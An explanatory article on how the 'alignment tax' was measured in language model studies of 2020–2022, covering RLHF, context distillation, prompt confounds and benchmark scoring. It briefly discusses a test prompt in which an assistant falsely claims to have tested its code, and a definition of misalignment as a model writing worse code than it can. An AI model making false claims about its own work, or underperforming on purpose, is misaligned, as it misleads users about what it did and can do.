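# How the alignment tax was measured in language model experiments of 2020 and 2021

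## What an alignment tax is and how the first experiments set out to measure it

An alignment tax is the disadvantage of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, such as lower performance, greater use of computing power, more staff time or a later release. An aligned system, loosely, is one that tries to do what the people in charge of it want. In the entry on the term at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, markovial and Dakara say they expect real systems to fall between two extremes. At one extreme, aligning a system has no disadvantage, so nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version. At the other, aligning it destroys all of its performance, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none.

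In that middle range, a developer has to consider whether anyone will use an aligned model that is worse or more expensive. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind some of the first measurements, argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a significant tax unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them. Suppose several companies have equally capable models, and one company's model loses some ability when it is aligned. Customers who need that ability then have a reason to leave. Leike thinks even a 10 percent penalty might be prohibitive, because customers can switch models easily. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he grants that the products also differed in other ways.

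On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the default for its customers. In *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022), Leike said that InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic tests, but that reviewers and trial customers much preferred it. Whether InstructGPT carried an alignment tax therefore depends on whether one measures test scores or user preference.

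### From a talk to a measurement

The term goes back to "Current work in AI alignment", a talk by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. He gave it in San Francisco at EA Global 2019, an effective altruism conference. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, which dates the talk to 29 August 2019, this is the first recorded use, and Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano reasoned that people would compromise on alignment only if there were some tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what they want and having one that is competent. The tax is the size of the gap between the two, or in his words "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

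In markovial and Dakara's summary, he saw two ways to deal with the tax. One is to persuade companies and governments to accept it and hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce the tax through technical work, either by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a short post that presents the talk, includes its main diagram. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted in a comment on the post that the diagram applies the tax to alignment, not competence. The tax therefore includes only the extra money spent on giving a system the right motivation, while money spent on making it work better is an ordinary development cost.

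The first researchers to measure the tax in language models considered only lost performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, written at the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) describe the worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) use the term for lower scores on standard tests after training. They cite Leike's concern that a high tax gives people an incentive to use models that are unaligned but more capable, and that this incentive would be worse with highly capable future systems.

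### How a base model becomes an assistant

A base model, such as the original GPT-3, is a language model that has learned only to predict text, most of it from the internet. It continues a request with whatever text seems likely to follow, which may not be an answer. In an example Leike gave Kahn, a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it may well produce similar requests about climate change or the big bang.

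The easiest remedy is prompting. The developer puts text in front of the user's request, such as a few sample conversations with a helpful assistant, and the model continues in the same style. Prompting does not change the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learns in training. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Researchers call a test "zero-shot" if the prompt contains no worked examples of the task and "few-shot" if it contains several.

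Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's parameters. People write good answers to a set of requests, and the developer trains the base model further to imitate those answers. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote the answers, and the training set had roughly 13,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on the result. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the procedure for summaries of posts on the website Reddit. People look at two summaries of the same post and pick the better one. From many such choices the researchers train a reward model, which starts as a copy of the SFT model but outputs a single score r for a text and its summary. For each comparison, training pushes down the quantity

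loss = −log σ( r(preferred summary) − r(rejected summary) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores thus becomes an estimate of how likely people are to prefer one summary to the other. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means about 73 percent.

In the last stage the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the parameters so that scores rise. Left unchecked, this would drive the model towards odd outputs unlike any that the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty:

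R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ p_RL(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ]

Here x is the request, y the answer, and p the probability that each version of the model assigns to that answer. The penalty grows as the new model favours answers to which the SFT model gave low probability, and β sets its strength. Because the penalty keeps the new model close to the SFT model, it does not restore abilities that the base model had and SFT weakened. To repair losses on standard tests, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. They call this variant PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" in their paper refers to it unless they specify otherwise.

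### Losing an ability and failing to elicit it

The standard tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a set way of scoring the answers, usually by program. When a model's benchmark score drops after an alignment step, the training may have damaged the ability being tested, or the model may still have the ability but no longer use it on the test. Getting a model to use an ability it already has is called elicitation, and failures of elicitation distort scores both before and after the alignment step.

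Ouyang and colleagues give a good example from the base model, GPT-3. They showed it a short program and asked what one of the variables was for. GPT-3 listed four lettered options, as if the question came from a multiple-choice exam, without choosing one. Over repeated tries, it answered the question about half the time. The failed attempt alone would have suggested that GPT-3 could not read the program.

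In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, Leike and his co-lead Ryan Lowe suggest that RLHF mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out by prompting. They argue that RLHF could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of the original training.

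If poor elicitation can hide some of a base model's ability, a higher score after alignment is ambiguous. For example, if it hides 10 points of ability on a benchmark, and an alignment step brings out all 10 but destroys 4, the measured score rises by 6 and the loss of 4 goes undetected. A score can also fall when no ability is lost, because an aligned model that answers in a polite full sentence may fail a test whose scoring program expects one word.

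Researchers can check whether a model has lost an ability or just doesn't show it under the original prompt by running the test again with other prompts. If the score recovers, the ability was never lost. A score that stays low is weaker evidence of a loss, because an untried prompt might work better. The distinction matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what the training did to the model, though a customer who only uses the model in its default form may not care.

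### The general form and the choices inside it

All the early performance measurements fit one formula:

tax = M(baseline) − M(aligned)

M is some measure of performance. If the baseline scores 70 on a benchmark and the aligned model 67, the tax is 3 points. If the aligned model scores 72, the tax is −2, which Askell and colleagues call an alignment "bonus". Leike defines the performance tax the same way and adds that it always applies to a particular capability. (He counts development effort and delay as separate taxes.) An average across capabilities can therefore be misleading. InstructGPT, for example, trailed GPT-3 on translation but beat it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

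Computing the tax requires specifying the alignment step, the baseline, the metric M, and what stays fixed between the two models.

In practice, M(aligned) means the score of a model after some alignment step, and these steps vary enormously in strength. A prompt is a far lighter intervention than RLHF, and Askell and colleagues warn that a small tax from their prompt does not mean more intensive methods will have none. Neither team claimed to have an aligned model. Ouyang and colleagues call theirs "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". They also concede that they could not infer what a model believes, so they measured whether its statements were true rather than whether it was honest. Christiano had in mind an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants, and the tax for that could be quite different.

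The baseline can be the base model without a prompt, the base model with a good prompt, or a model that has already had some fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used all three. To find a fair prompt for GPT-3, two of them spent an hour each writing candidates, and the team kept the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to unprompted GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, but to the prompted version only 71 percent of the time.

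Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a program can grade. The InstructGPT team found that classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. A real drop on a question-answering benchmark can therefore affect little of what customers do. Human preference ratings cover more of these uses, but they depend on what raters notice and like.

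Finally, a difference in scores is evidence about the alignment step only if little else changed, and often something else did. When Askell and colleagues added their prompt, they also rewrote the test problems as exchanges between a human and an assistant. Stiennon and colleagues found that their RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and that length explained about a third of the gap between the RLHF and SFT models at 6.7 billion parameters.

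### The three studies

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether training on human judgments gives better summaries than imitating summaries that people had written. Their main baseline was an SFT model. They did not present their results as an alignment tax, but the study belongs with the other two because Ouyang and colleagues adopted its method and its practice of scoring models by human preference.

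Askell and colleagues tested models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with and without a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. They called it the HHH prompt, for helpful, honest and harmless. Two team members wrote it ad hoc before the team had built any evaluations, so they could not have tuned it to those. The team also tried context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to behave as if it had been given the prompt.

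Ouyang and colleagues applied SFT and then RLHF to GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using requests from real customers.

| Study | Alignment step | Baseline | Metric M | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | RLHF on comparisons of summaries | SFT models, some of them larger | How often people prefer the model's summary to the Reddit poster's own | The task; summary length only in a separate analysis |
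| Askell and colleagues | HHH prompt, or context distillation | The same model without the prompt | Two Python coding benchmarks; Lambada, a word-prediction test | Model size; not the format of the problems |
| Ouyang and colleagues | SFT, then RLHF (PPO or PPO-ptx) | GPT-3, plain or prompted; SFT models | Public benchmarks; human preference | Architecture; not always model size |

The InstructGPT paper appeared in March 2022, but OpenAI had put the first InstructGPT model into its API, the interface through which customers use its models, as a trial version in January 2021. That model had only supervised fine-tuning. All the prompts for the reinforcement learning stage came from requests that customers sent to it. The RLHF models in the paper must therefore date from between January 2021 and 27 January 2022, when OpenAI announced the results and made InstructGPT the default. The models that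 customers received that day were updated versions, which OpenAI had trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method, so the published scores are for similar but not identical models.

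## Benchmark scores with and without an assistant prompt

The HHH prompt was the easiest of the alignment steps to test, because the same model can be tested with and without it. Askell and colleagues made this comparison on two tests of Python programming and one of word prediction. On the programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of their smaller models and raised those of the two largest. On word prediction, it slightly lowered the scores of models of every size.

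### The models and the prompt

The seven models had 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, so each was roughly three to five times the size of the one before. The team trained them all on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 90 percent from natural language and 10 percent from Python code. For the programming tests, the team trained the models on another 100 billion tokens of Python. Since the models share a design and a training set, comparing them shows how the effect of the prompt changes with size.

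Each model can read at most 8,192 tokens at once. The prompt leaves room for only about 1,500 tokens of text after it, so it is roughly 6,700 tokens long, or four-fifths of the limit.

The user jareddk posted the full text of the prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. It opens with a short description of an assistant that tries to be helpful, polite and honest, and that admits when it is unsure. The 14 conversations that follow cover topics such as salt in pasta water, a famous physics abstract, a friend's parenting and a tingling hand. None of them shows the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous.

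Two of the conversations are about Python. In one, the assistant writes a complete function that flattens nested dictionaries. In the other, it teaches a beginner about print statements and loops. The prompt therefore gives a model a worked example of the kind of code it has to write in a programming test.

### Context distillation

A long prompt takes up space in the context window and computing power on every request. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text avoids this but has a different effect, which Askell and colleagues illustrate with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common and does not predict that its next text will begin with 64.

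The paper introduces context distillation to get round both problems. Training minimises

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is a piece of ordinary text, p₀ is the original model reading X after the prompt, and p_θ is the model in training, which sees only X. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single next token it is

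D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

summed over the possible tokens i. It is 0 when the two models agree exactly. If the prompted model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model in training gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19, and training pushes it down.

The team put the prompt in front of many text samples, half of them ordinary training text and half questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. They ran the 52 billion parameter model over the samples and, for each next token, stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely choices and the combined probability of all other tokens as a 51st category. They then fine-tuned models of every size to match these probabilities.

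In the 2021 experiment, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was the teacher for all the others. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), a paper on context distillation, defines it as using the same model for teacher and student, which was true only for the largest model. The smaller models learned from a stronger model as well as from the prompt, which could have raised their scores and hidden some of the tax.

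Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many but not all of the paper's evaluations, and raters who talked to both versions only slightly preferred the prompted one. Distillation's advantage over plain fine-tuning on the prompt shrank considerably when the team also gave the trained models a short prompt. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) still uses a variant of the method to train models on prompts for medical questions and safety classification.

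### The programming tests

HumanEval, one of the two programming benchmarks, comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex. It has 164 problems, handwritten so that the answers would not already be in the training data. The model gets a function's signature (the line with its name and inputs) and docstring (a description of what it should do) and writes the rest. A program then runs the result through an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The other benchmark, QuixBugs, began as a set of faulty programs for software to repair. Askell and colleagues had the model write each function from scratch instead.

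HumanEval scores depend on how many attempts a model gets. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, for example, pass@1 is 20 percent and pass@5 is about 78 percent.

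On both benchmarks, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the 13 and 52 billion parameter models did noticeably better. The paper plots these results as curves without stating the scores, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. The benchmarks are also small, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confuses small models. This is plausible, since earlier research had found that larger models are better at learning from their context. But the extra Python training may also have contributed to the small models' lower scores. The team take the large models' good scores as a sign that training on 100 billion tokens of code had not destroyed their ability to read ordinary English. Small models tend to forget more when they are trained on something new, so they may have lost some of that ability.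 If so, the code training caused part of their alignment tax, and small models without that training might have scored better with the prompt.

The sampling settings could also have favoured one side of the comparison. A language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. For a 679 million parameter Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best with one attempt per problem and 0.8 was best with 100. Askell and colleagues used 0.6 throughout and noted that they had not optimised it. If the prompt makes a model more or less certain of its next token, a temperature that suits the model with the prompt may not suit it without. In Anthropic's next paper on the subject, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues tried five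 temperatures on their largest code models and compared the best result from each.

### The reworded question

A bigger problem is that the test problems were rewritten as conversations. Without the prompt, a model continued the programming problem. In the rewritten version, a user asks for help with a Python function and gives its signature and docstring. The assistant cheerfully agrees and adds, "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct". The signature and docstring then appear again, and the model writes the code from there.

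The assurance about testing could easily raise the score by itself, because code that follows a claim of successful testing in ordinary text is probably better than average.

An experiment on Codex by Chen and colleagues supports this. They placed three solved examples before each HumanEval problem, either all correct or all containing a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. It also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. When the examples were buggy, an explicit instruction to write correct code helped a little. So a code model performs below its best when given only the problem, and larger models respond more strongly to signs of quality in the prompt. Large models should therefore gain from a prompt that contains a good Python function and a claim of testing, whether or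 not it also describes a kind and honest assistant.

A change of format unrelated to alignment can produce the pattern of lower scores for small models and higher scores for large ones. Bai and colleagues saw this tendency when they listed the possible answers in multiple-choice questions.

The assurance is also false, since the model has not run any code. Askell and colleagues define an honest assistant as one that is honest about its own capabilities, among other things, and they worry about a model that implies it can book a flight. The assistant in the HHH prompt handles this better. After writing the dictionary function, it suggests that the user try it and report any problems. Some of the measured bonus may therefore depend on a sentence that the kind of assistant they wanted would not say.

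Two more runs would have separated these effects: one with the reworded question but no HHH prompt, and one with the prompt and the bare question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 30 on the bare problems, 36 with the new wording alone, and 34 with the new wording and the prompt. Comparing only the first and last scores gives a bonus of 4 points, although adding the prompt to the reworded question lowered the score by 2. The published comparison cannot rule out this case or the reverse, in which the new wording lowered the score and the prompt raised it by more, though the Codex results make the reverse less likely.

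### Predicting the last word

Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when that word depends on the whole passage. In one example, a woman named Helen thinks about the courage of her elderly companion, Miss Mabel. The passage ends with a line of speech followed by "replied", and the model has to add "Helen".

For the prompted run, the team again used a conversation in which a user asks for a story and the assistant offers the passage as a draft. Both the prompt and context distillation led to a small tax, which did not differ significantly between small and large models.

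Askell and colleagues tested three versions of Lambada and found that this choice of format changed scores much more than the prompt did. The official version is in lower case, with typos and stray spaces around the punctuation. The second is a tidier version made by OpenAI, and the third is a fill-in-the-blank version from the GPT-3 experiments. A small loss could therefore come from presenting the passage as a draft for a user, and a different introduction might remove the loss or make it worse.

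They also suggest that the dependence on format might itself be an alignment problem. If a model can work out the missing word in a tidy passage, a user would want it to do so in an untidy one. The team found that the HHH prompt did not narrow the gap between formats. So whatever effect the prompt had on the large models' code performance, it did not fix elicitation failures in general.

The same prompt helped large models write code but slightly hurt them on Lambada. This is probably because predicting the next word of a story is almost exactly what the models did in training, so they already use most of the ability they have. A prompt can bring out little more, and 14 conversations on other subjects are mostly a distraction. On programming problems the models had more unused ability, and the prompt and the new wording gave them several cues to use it.

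Lambada is also the only one of the three benchmarks for which the paper shows the effect of distillation. Unlike a prompt, distillation could in principle destroy an ability. The small drop in the distilled model's Lambada score is only weak evidence of such a loss, because the prompted model's score also dropped slightly and the distilled model had learned to imitate the prompted one.

Later work suggests that a single test of word prediction was too narrow to show how distillation affects a model's abilities. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) used a form of the method to teach new facts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion parameters. In the version that learned the most, the model's coding score fell only from 78.7 to 77.4, but its score for following instructions fell from 80.7 to 74.5. Ordinary fine-tuning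 lowered the scores further, to 69.5 and 65.8. The training was meant to add knowledge rather than align the model, so the results do not apply directly to alignment, but they show that distillation can have a negligible effect on one ability and substantially weaken another. *When Context Returns* (2026) describes a different side effect, in which a distilled model can perform worse when it is given the original context again.

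### Which unaligned model to compare with

A gain from elicitation is arguably still a gain to the user. Chen and colleagues go further and treat a model's failure to use an ability as misalignment. By their account, a model is misaligned if it can write better code and can detect that the user wants it, but writes worse code. On that view, drawing out hidden ability is part of an alignment method's purpose, so the resulting gain is a real alignment bonus.

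This is a fair point about usefulness, but measuring an alignment tax means comparing an aligned system with the unaligned alternative, and a developer with no interest in alignment can write prompts too. That developer could keep the good Python example and the claim of testing but drop the polite assistant. The proper baseline is therefore a model with the best prompt its developer can find for the task, which Askell and colleagues did not test.

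In Bai and colleagues' HumanEval results, the sign of the alignment tax depended on whether the original code model was given a prompt. Their largest code model scored higher after RLHF than before it, which is a negative tax. But when they gave the original model a prompt with a couple of code examples, it scored slightly higher than the RLHF model, which is a small positive tax.

### What a prompt can show about the tax

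How much a tax matters also depends on how much the method improves alignment. Askell and colleagues wrote roughly 200 pairs of responses, each with one response that was more helpful, honest or harmless than the other, and tested how often a model favoured the better one. The prompt raised the scores, and larger models did better with it. It also reduced the toxicity of the models' text, but that comparison has the same kind of confound as the measurement of the tax, because the team changed the question as well as adding the prompt. They asked the prompted models to finish a sentence in a non-toxic way, but gave the plain models only the start of the sentence.

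The team called the effect "modest when measured against the overall goal of alignment". They suspected that a prompt may only get a model to imitate a blend of what it saw in training, so the model could appear honest without keeping track of what it can and cannot do. They also doubted that prompts would work as simply on models trained in other ways, such as with reinforcement learning.

The experiment shows only that a large model of 2021 could be given several thousand words of friendly conversation and still write Python no worse than it did from the bare problem, at least when the question used the team's wording. This mattered because a prompt that ruined the model's code would have been useless as an easy first step. Askell and colleagues had good reason not to extend the result to "more intensive alignment interventions". If a prompt hurts performance on some task, the developer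 can get the original model back by leaving the prompt out, but after fine-tuning or RLHF, that is possible only if the developer has kept a copy of the unaligned model.

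## Benchmark scores before and after training on human feedback

Ouyang and colleagues ran the original GPT-3 and its fine-tuned versions on the same public benchmarks. Training with PPO alone lowered most of the scores on tests where a model writes its own answer, by as much as 20.6 points at 175 billion parameters. Also training the model to predict ordinary text (PPO-ptx) recovered most of the lost points when the prompt contained worked examples. Without examples, a loss of 12.3 points remained on one benchmark.

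Five of the benchmarks matter most here. SQuADv2 has questions about a short passage, including some that the passage does not answer. DROP questions require a model to compare, count or add up things in a passage. QuAC has a series of questions about one passage, and later questions can depend on earlier ones. The other two are French-to-English translation and HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test.

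### The PPO-ptx objective

PPO-ptx adds a third term to the reward and penalty of plain PPO. It adjusts the model's parameters to maximise

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( p_RL(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log p_RL(z) ]

where x and y are again the request and the answer, E stands for an average, and z is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data.

The same 6-billion-parameter reward model computed the reward r(x, y) for InstructGPT models of all three sizes. The team shifted the rewards so that answers written by its contractors scored 0 on average.

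The next term, the KL penalty, penalizes the new model for moving away from the SFT model. Its coefficient, β, is 0.02. Suppose the new model writes an answer of 100 tokens and gives each token 10 percent more probability than the SFT model did. The logarithm of the ratio is then 100 × log 1.1, or about 9.5, and the penalty is 0.19. An increase of 0.2 in the reward model's score would more than offset this.

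The last term is the pretraining term, with γ set to 27.8. Setting γ to 0 gives plain PPO. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the model gives the text that follows a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls. Maximising it therefore keeps the model good at predicting text, GPT-3's original task. The team used eight pieces of ordinary text for every answer in the reinforcement learning stage, or about 2 million pieces for 256,000 answers, which made training slower.

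Even the plain PPO models had some pretraining data mixed into their fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained them with SFT for two passes over the contractors' answers, with 10 percent pretraining data added. The SFT models in the published results were trained separately, for 16 passes. The PPO models did not start from those models, so the gap between their scores does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

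### Two attempts to repair the losses

Holding the model closer to where it started, the simplest way to try to prevent losses, did not fully restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it lowered the reward a lot. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3 billion parameter model by turning off the pretraining term and raising β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. For this experiment they also measured the distance from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model, so the penalty pulled towards the model with the higher scores.

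The pretraining term worked much better. With γ at 20 or more, the small model's scores on both benchmarks recovered from their earlier drop. Higher values lowered the reward somewhat, but human ratings hardly depended on the exact value, and the team chose 27.8 for all three sizes.

The two terms probably have different effects because they apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the models only on answers to customers' requests, so a model can behave much like GPT-3 on those and still drift on a reading comprehension exam. The pretraining term covers a broad sample of internet text. Ouyang and colleagues also conclude that the pretraining data was critical to recovering the benchmark scores.

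The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP slightly overstate the recovery, because the team used those two benchmarks to test values of γ. HellaSwag and translation are fairer tests. The amount of training also mattered. When the team trained the small PPO-ptx model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

PPO-ptx may also be somewhat less truthful than plain PPO. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.2 percent for plain PPO and 68.9 percent for PPO-ptx. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the gap between the two PPO versions widened, with plain PPO at 58.8 percent and PPO-ptx at 31.5 percent. But the effect is not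 consistent, because with that instruction and no sample questions, PPO-ptx scored 49.4 percent and plain PPO 38.2 percent.

### The scores of the largest models

The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models. F1 and BLEU measure how well a model's words match a reference answer or translation. The baseline is GPT-3, and a negative tax means that a model scored higher than GPT-3.

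| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Tax, PPO | Tax, PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | Few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 17.80 | −0.18 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | Zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 20.62 | 4.45 |
| DROP (F1) | Few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 7.49 | 1.93 |
| DROP (F1) | Zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 14.45 | 12.30 |
| QuAC (F1) | Few-shot | 45.38 | 36.00 | 46.99 | 9.38 | −1.61 |
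| QuAC (F1) | Zero-shot | 42.55 | 34.52 | 41.60 | 8.03 | 0.95 |
| French to English (BLEU) | Few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 13.35 | 3.17 |
| French to English (BLEU) | Zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 14.76 | 4.64 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | Few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 3.2 | −2.9 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 3.8 | −2.6 |

In their abstract, Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as having "minimal performance regressions on public NLP datasets". This describes the few-shot results for PPO-ptx fairly, since the largest loss among these five benchmarks is 3.2 points and three of the scores went up, but it describes the zero-shot results poorly. On zero-shot DROP, PPO-ptx lost 45 percent of GPT-3's score, and the pretraining term recovered only about 2 of the 14 points that plain PPO had lost. Ouyang and colleagues are more cautious when they discuss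 the results, and name DROP, SQuADv2 and translation as tests on which InstructGPT still trails GPT-3. On SQuADv2, this is true only in the zero-shot setting.

The zero-shot rows are closer to the performance a customer gets when typing a request without examples. For judging whether the model kept an ability after the training, the few-shot rows are better evidence, because worked examples show the model what kind of answer the test requires.

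The SFT model's zero-shot DROP score was 15.79, almost 12 points below GPT-3's. With four sample passages in the prompt, it scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3. SFT had evidently left the model able to answer such questions but changed how it answered when the prompt included no examples of the format.

For plain PPO, the few-shot examples halved the score loss on DROP but barely reduced it on SQuADv2. Training may have damaged the model's abilities or given it a habit that a few examples could not override. The success of the pretraining term does not show which happened, because the term was active throughout training and could have prevented either.

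Some other scores rose. On RTE, a test of whether a conclusion follows from a passage, the few-shot score rose from 61.4 percent for GPT-3 to 71.1 for PPO and 76.5 for PPO-ptx. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the three models scored within a point of each other. The summarisation scores also improved, but the published rows for news articles and Reddit posts are identical for every model and size. At least one row is presumably a copying error, so those gains are weak evidence of improvement.

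### How a correct answer can score badly

SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC all use the F1 score. *SQuAD* (2016), the paper behind the original version of SQuADv2, defines it as the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of a reference answer, ignoring their order, punctuation and articles. *BOS Summary* (2026), which still scores QuAC this way, gives the formulas:

P = shared words / words in the model's answer

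R = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision and R is recall. Each question gets an F1 between 0 and 1, and benchmarks usually report the average multiplied by 100. Every extra word lowers precision, so a model that puts the right answer in a sentence can lose most of the credit.

In a sample DROP question from the InstructGPT paper, a passage lists the age groups in a city, and the model has to name the second largest. The reference answer is "25 to 44", and a model that writes exactly that gets an F1 score of 1. A model could also answer correctly with "The age group with the second most people was those aged 25 to 44, who made up 15.3% of the population." Excluding articles, this answer has 18 words, and 3 of them match the reference, so its recall is 1, its precision is 3/18, and its F1 is 0.29. The wrong answer "18 to 24" gets a higher F1, 0.33,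 because one of its three words, "to", matches the reference.

A model can also lose credit for correctly declining to answer. The SQuADv2 prompt included an instruction to reply "Not in background" if the passage did not contain the answer. A model that wrote "The passage does not say" would score 0.29 because its reply shares only one word with that phrase. The evaluation program also cut off every response at the first line break, so an answer that came after an introductory line would not count.

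People also lose points for wording. When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's, the average F1 was 86.8, and most mismatches came from including or leaving out nonessential words.

The effect can be much larger for assistants. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) measured it on four models, including GPT-3.5, a close relative of InstructGPT. Graduate students checked 1,200 answers to factual questions and judged 961 of them correct. The correct answers had an average F1 of 0.45 but an average recall of 0.85. When a correct answer had a very low F1, the most common reason was that the answer was more elaborate than the reference. The prompts contained no worked examples, so the results apply most directly to InstructGPT's zero-shot scores.

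The way the benchmarks are scored probably explains a good part of the losses. On HellaSwag, RTE and the film reviews, the scoring program picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model's writing style has no direct effect. In the few-shot setting, plain PPO lost 3.2 points on HellaSwag, gained 9.7 on RTE and showed no change on the film reviews. It lost 7 to 18 points on SQuADv2, DROP, QuAC and translation, which are all scored by comparing the model's own wording with a reference.

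But scoring can't explain every loss. The HellaSwag loss is small, but it has nothing to do with long answers. Plain PPO's score also fell from 79.8 to 65.4 percent on a few-shot test of pronoun reference, where the program accepted any reply containing the right name. That test has only 104 questions, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Ouyang and colleagues released their models' written answers. Regrading these by hand would show how much of the measured alignment tax comes from wrong answers rather than correct but wordy ones. Measuring recall instead would take less work, but it gives full credit to a model that lists every possible answer.

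*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) found that other kinds of fine-tuning can also lower a score without erasing the knowledge behind it. A model that writes a paragraph is still a problem for a customer who needs a short answer that another program can read, but that is much easier to fix than lost knowledge.

### Does the tax grow with model size?

A tax that grew with model size would be a bad sign for later, larger models. Under plain PPO, the drop in zero-shot SQuADv2 score did grow, from 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters to 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion. These drops were 13, 19 and 32 percent of GPT-3's score at each size. The largest PPO model scored 43.7, slightly below the smallest one's 45.4.

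The other benchmarks are less tidy. These are the zero-shot losses under plain PPO, in points:

| Benchmark | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 |
| DROP | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| QuAC | 3.1 | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| French to English | 10.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| HellaSwag | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

Only SQuADv2 and DROP rise at every step. The largest model had the largest loss on four of the five benchmarks, but three sizes are very few for judging a trend, and the training settings differed. The team tried a range of learning rates (how far each update moves the parameters) for the two smaller models, but was able to try only two for the largest. A less suitable learning rate could have added to the largest model's losses.

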